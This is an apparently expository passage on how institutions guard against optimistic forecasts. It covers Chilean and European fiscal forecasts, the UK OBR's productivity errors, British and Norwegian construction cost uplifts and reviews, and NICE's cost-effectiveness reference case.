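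A government can miss a fiscal target by overspending as well as by forecasting badly. USS's *Claves del Informe de Finanzas Públicas primer trimestre de 2025* (2025) attributes Chile's 2024 miss mainly to errors in revenue forecasts and too little restraint on spending. Torres describes the overestimation of revenue as systematic. The *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025), from the country's independent fiscal council, the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo, calls the miss extraordinary for a year without a crisis.

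The panels estimate trend output and the long-run copper price, but the finance ministry's budget office forecasts the revenue. Raising the revenue forecast is an obvious way for a ministry to make its budget look better. An honest mistake could have produced the same run of misses, and three years are too few to distinguish deliberate optimism from error. The budget office's own report, *Cumplimiento Ley de Responsabilidad Fiscal* (Dirección de Presupuestos, 2025), lists better revenue projections first among its remedies.

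The council reviews the budget office's calculations but can't overrule them. It had warned that the government might miss the 2024 target, and in a hearing published by the Senado (2024) it reminded legislators that its recommendations were not binding.

### Independent forecasts in Europe

Frankel and Schreger tested whether independent forecasters help governments under more pressure than Chile was during its copper boom. Among euro countries above the 3% deficit limit, those with an independent body that published its own budget forecasts had a smaller bias, by 2.7% of GDP at one year and 2.8% at two. That is enough to offset the extra optimism associated with breaking the limit.

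No European Union country in Frankel and Schreger's data was legally required to use the independent forecast, so the effect would have had to come from embarrassment or better information. They warn that countries which care about honest forecasts may be more likely to create independent bodies. Their data recorded what each institution did in 2010, and they had to assume that it had done the same since it was founded.

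From 2013 the European Union gave national fiscal bodies a formal role, and by 2015 nearly all euro countries had an independent body that either produced the economic forecasts behind the budget or endorsed the ministry's. Cronin and McQuinn (2020), in *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?*, examined forecasts for 2013 to 2018 and found that the bias had reversed. Governments now predicted too little growth, and so did the European Commission.

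The watchdogs may not be the cause, because the economy was recovering over the same years and forecasters often miss the strength of a recovery. The European Union's output rose from 2.9% below its normal level in 2013 to slightly above it by 2018. The Commission's forecasts had the same pessimistic bias, which also suggests a common cause outside national finance ministries. Cronin and McQuinn don't regard unduly low forecasts as a success, since the reforms were supposed to make forecasts accurate.

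Other studies they review reach different conclusions about what fiscal councils achieve. One by Commission staff found that councils reduced optimism but did not make forecasts more accurate. Another found no meaningful effect on errors in growth forecasts. These results are compatible with the large effect in Frankel and Schreger's study, which concerned budget forecasts by governments already in trouble. Many private forecasters also predict growth, but outsiders know much less than a ministry about next year's spending.

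Moving forecasting to an international organisation doesn't guarantee neutrality. Merola and Pérez (2012) found in *Fiscal forecast errors* that governments' forecasts were no worse than those of international organisations, which also showed some political distortion.

### Independent but wrong

The United Kingdom went further than most of Europe in 2010 by creating the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to make the official economic and budget forecasts. The OBR chooses the growth assumptions, while ministers decide on taxes and spending. One of its most important assumptions is about productivity, the amount an average worker produces in an hour, because productivity largely determines how fast wages and tax receipts can grow.

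British productivity grew by about 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis. For most of the 2010s, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast a return to close to that rate, and each time growth fell short it moved the expected recovery to a later date. Actual growth was nearer 0.5% a year. If productivity grows by 0.5% a year instead of a forecast 2%, output per hour is about 7% below the forecast after five years.

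The OBR made its first large correction in November 2017, when it cut its forecast by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. In November 2025 it made another, cutting its medium-term forecast from 1.3% to 1.0%. It estimated that this change alone would reduce tax receipts in 2029–30 by £16 billion, but higher forecasts for wages and inflation more than offset this.

The Treasury used the same productivity assumption for income tax, company profits and the test of whether the government would meet its borrowing rules, so a mistake in it affected all three in the same direction.

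The OBR's run of optimistic errors probably arose because forecasters trusted a long historical trend in productivity and were slow to accept that it had broken. The same errors from a ministry would have looked like political bias, but the OBR had little to gain from optimism, and the Bank of England also spent years expecting a productivity recovery that didn't come. Independence removed one reason for error, but the UK's official forecasts still erred in the direction that made the public finances look better.

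Politicians can also change what the independent forecaster has to assume. Frankel gives the example of the United States Congressional Budget Office, which has to base its main forecast on current law. Politicians passed tax cuts with an expiry date so that the office would forecast only a limited loss of revenue, while openly saying they meant to extend the cuts later.

### Uplifts in British construction

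Budget forecasters get a result every year. A railway may take ten or fifteen, by which time the people who estimated its cost have usually moved on. Flyvbjerg, who distinguishes self-deception from deliberate misrepresentation in cost estimates, argues that planners can limit both by ignoring most of what makes their project special. His method, reference-class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Find a group of comparable projects that somebody has already finished.
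2. Work out how far their final costs exceeded the estimates.
3. Raise the new project's estimate by enough to give it an acceptable chance of staying within budget.

The UK Department for Transport adopted uplifts based on this method in 2004. For a rail project, planners had to add 40% to the cost estimate to accept an even chance of an overrun, or 57% to reduce the chance to one in five. For roads, the uplifts were 15% and 32%. The department set these percentages from past projects, so a promoter could no longer justify a smaller uplift by arguing that its project had better managers.

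The UK Treasury had taken a slightly different approach for public projects in general, based on a 2002 review of 50 large projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. The review gave a range of uplifts to construction costs for each type of project, with upper limits of 24% for standard buildings and 66% for unusual civil engineering. Planners start from the upper limit and reduce the uplift as they show they have dealt with particular risks. This rewards good preparation, but it also lets a promoter use paperwork to negotiate a lower uplift.

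Both versions leave the base estimate to the promoter. A promoter who knows that the department will add 40% can leave some costs out of that estimate, or describe an unusual project as a standard one. The uplift also depends on the comparison group, and a group of ordinary tramways will give a much smaller uplift than a group of tramways through historic city centres.

Edinburgh's tram was one of the first tests of the rail uplifts. The promoters estimated the cost of one proposed line at £255 million and added 25% for contingencies, making about £320 million. The uplifts gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million, a 57% uplift, for a four-in-five chance. The city eventually spent £776 million on a route that combined parts of two planned lines and was shorter than intended. Because the route changed, the overrun can't be calculated by subtracting the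 estimate from the final cost. The uplifts moved the estimate in the right direction, but even 57% looks small given the final cost.

It is hard to tell from overruns whether uplifts work. Suppose a railway is estimated at £100 million and ends up costing £140 million, an overrun of 40%. If the department adds 40% to the estimate at the start, the same railway has no overrun, though it still costs £140 million. Now suppose that designers and contractors learn that £140 million is available, and the cost rises to £155 million. The reported overrun is only 11%, but the public has paid £15 million more than it would have without the uplift.

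A fall in overruns could therefore reflect better forecasts, larger budgets or both. To find out whether the uplift itself raises spending, researchers would have to compare the cost of similar work, such as a kilometre of track, on projects with and without it. That is difficult because few railways are alike. A realistic budget still helps a government decide whether to build at all, since it may prefer to spend the money on something else if it knows the railway will cost £140 million.

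### Norway's two budgets

Norway keeps part of the budget away from projects to try to stop them from spending their safety margin. Since 2000, outside consultants have had to review the cost estimates of large state projects, originally those above 500 million kroner, before parliament approves the money. The finance ministry hires the consultants through framework contracts, so the agency that wants the project doesn't choose its own reviewer.

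The consultants estimate a range of possible costs. Parliament normally sets the maximum budget near the figure that the project has an 85% chance of staying below, minus the cost of features that the agency could drop. The agency receives a lower target, which it has about an even chance of meeting. The ministry above it holds the difference between the two as a reserve, which the agency has to ask for.

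*Investing for Impact* (Samset and Volden, 2013) found that about 80% of the first 40 completed projects, or 32, had stayed within parliament's limit. If the consultants' estimates had been perfectly calibrated and the limits set exactly at the 85% level, the expected number would have been 34. The difference is well within the range of chance.

This is an unusually direct test of a forecasting rule because it compares stated probabilities with results, but it doesn't show how much the rule helped. *Cost overruns in road construction* (Odeck, 2004) covers 620 Norwegian road projects from the years before external review and reports an average overrun of only 7.9%, with individual results ranging from 59% under the estimate to 183% over. The two sets of results can't be used as a before-and-after comparison, because most of the earlier projects were much smaller than the ones the consultants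 now review, and the 2004 study measured average overruns instead of the share of projects within a limit.

Some of the optimism may also have moved to an earlier stage. Welde and Odeck (2017) found in *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* that estimates for Norwegian road projects rose substantially between the first proposal and parliament's approval. Local politicians may have promised the road and rejected the alternatives based on a much lower estimate before the consultants see a realistic one. In 2005, Norway added an earlier review, held before detailed planning begins, to check whether the state has chosen the right project.

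### Reference cases in health economics

Health economists have the most detailed rules about assumptions. They usually measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. They divide the treatment's extra cost by the QALYs gained to get its cost per QALY. A company that wants a health service to buy its drug has an interest in this figure being low.

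An expert panel in the United States proposed a reference case in 1996 to make cost-effectiveness studies comparable. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has had one since 2004. It specifies whose costs companies should count (those of the health and social care services), how they should measure quality of life, and how much they should discount future costs and health benefits (the standard rate is 3.5% a year for both). For many years NICE generally regarded treatments costing less than £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) as good value.

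The rules restrict the method more than they restrict the evidence. A trial might follow patients for two years when the company claims a benefit for twenty, so somebody has to assume how long the effect lasts. The company also has some freedom to choose which treatment to compare its drug with, how to structure the model and which studies to take its inputs from.

To see why these free choices matter, suppose a drug costs a one-off £15,000 more than the existing treatment and gives a patient an extra 0.1 QALYs a year.

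| How long the benefit lasts | Discount rate | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.5% | 0.45 | £33,200 |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 1.42 | £10,600 |
| 20 years | 1.5% | 1.72 | £8,700 |

The drug fails the cost-effectiveness test if its effect lasts five years and passes easily if it lasts twenty. Choosing a lower discount rate, which the reference case prevents, would make far less difference. A company could follow the rule on discount rates exactly and still get a cost per QALY that is too low by a factor of three.

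Studies of published analyses have found that sponsored ones are more likely to report favourable results. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell and colleagues, 2006) examined 494 studies and found that, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 per QALY were 3.2 times as high when industry had funded the study.

Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, repeated the analysis with 8,192 studies published up to 2021. Industry-sponsored studies had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 per QALY. If half of the independent studies fell below that threshold, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Among treatments that improved health at an extra cost, sponsored studies reported a cost per QALY 33% lower on average, for example £20,000 instead of £30,000.

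The favourable tilt was still there after 25 years of reference cases, though the reference cases may still have reduced it. Only some of the analyses in the collection followed such rules, and nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the rules. The ratio is lower in the newer study than in the older one, but the studies covered different treatments and used different adjustments.

The main confounder is the choice of what to study. A company is more likely to pay for an analysis of a drug it expects to do well, and less likely to publish a bad result. It can also set the price so that the drug's cost per QALY falls just below the health service's limit, in which case the low figure may be accurate.

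Comparing two analyses of the same drug removes part of this problem. Miners and colleagues (2005) did this for some of NICE's early appraisals, where both the manufacturer and an independent academic group had estimated the cost per QALY. The manufacturers' estimates were significantly lower. Most of these appraisals came before the 2004 reference case, so they are better evidence of why a rule might be needed than of how well it works. The academics may also have leaned towards caution because their job as reviewers was to find faults.

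NICE still asks academic groups to examine company models, and the groups often rerun the models with different assumptions about how long a treatment's benefit lasts. The reference case fixes the discount rate but leaves inputs like this one open, and the academic review checks them.

### Who sets the value and who checks it

| Design | Who sets the value | What remains free | Check against outcomes |
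|---|---|---|---|
| Euro deficit limit before 2013 | Governments make their own forecasts | Growth, revenue and normal output | Yearly, with weak penalties |
| Chile's panels | Independent experts, for trend output and copper | Revenue forecasts, spending and the target itself | Yearly, with a council that can only advise |
| UK budget forecasts | The OBR | Ministers' tax and spending plans | Regular published reviews |
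| UK construction uplifts | Government departments, from past projects | The base estimate and the comparison group | When a department updates its data |
| Norway's external review | Consultants hired by the finance ministry | Early estimates and the choice of project | Researchers follow completed projects |
| NICE's reference case | NICE, for the method | Duration of benefit and structure of the model | For some drugs, through later data |

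Chile's panels and the OBR independently supply numbers, whereas Norway's consultants and NICE's academic groups independently review numbers that others propose. A reviewer can catch a convenient assumption that the rule's designers did not anticipate, but has to argue each case. A panel avoids those arguments for the inputs it controls but has no say over the others.

The uplifts are the only design in the table whose value comes directly from past errors. That makes them hard to manipulate and easy to correct, as long as somebody keeps collecting final costs. But if builders improve, or if estimators start leaving things out because they expect the uplift, the old percentage will be wrong until enough new projects have finished to update it.

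Forecasters can be slow to correct an assumption even when feedback is quick. The OBR could compare its productivity forecast with new figures several times a year, and it publishes frank assessments of its errors, but it took seven years to make its first large cut. Each disappointing year had a plausible temporary explanation. A rule could require forecasters to publicly justify, though not necessarily change, an assumption that has missed in the same direction for, say, three years running.

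The consequences of being wrong also matter. Countries trying to join the euro could not pass the entry test with a forecast, because they first had to report a low enough deficit. After joining, a government over the deficit limit could gain another year by predicting that it would soon be under it.
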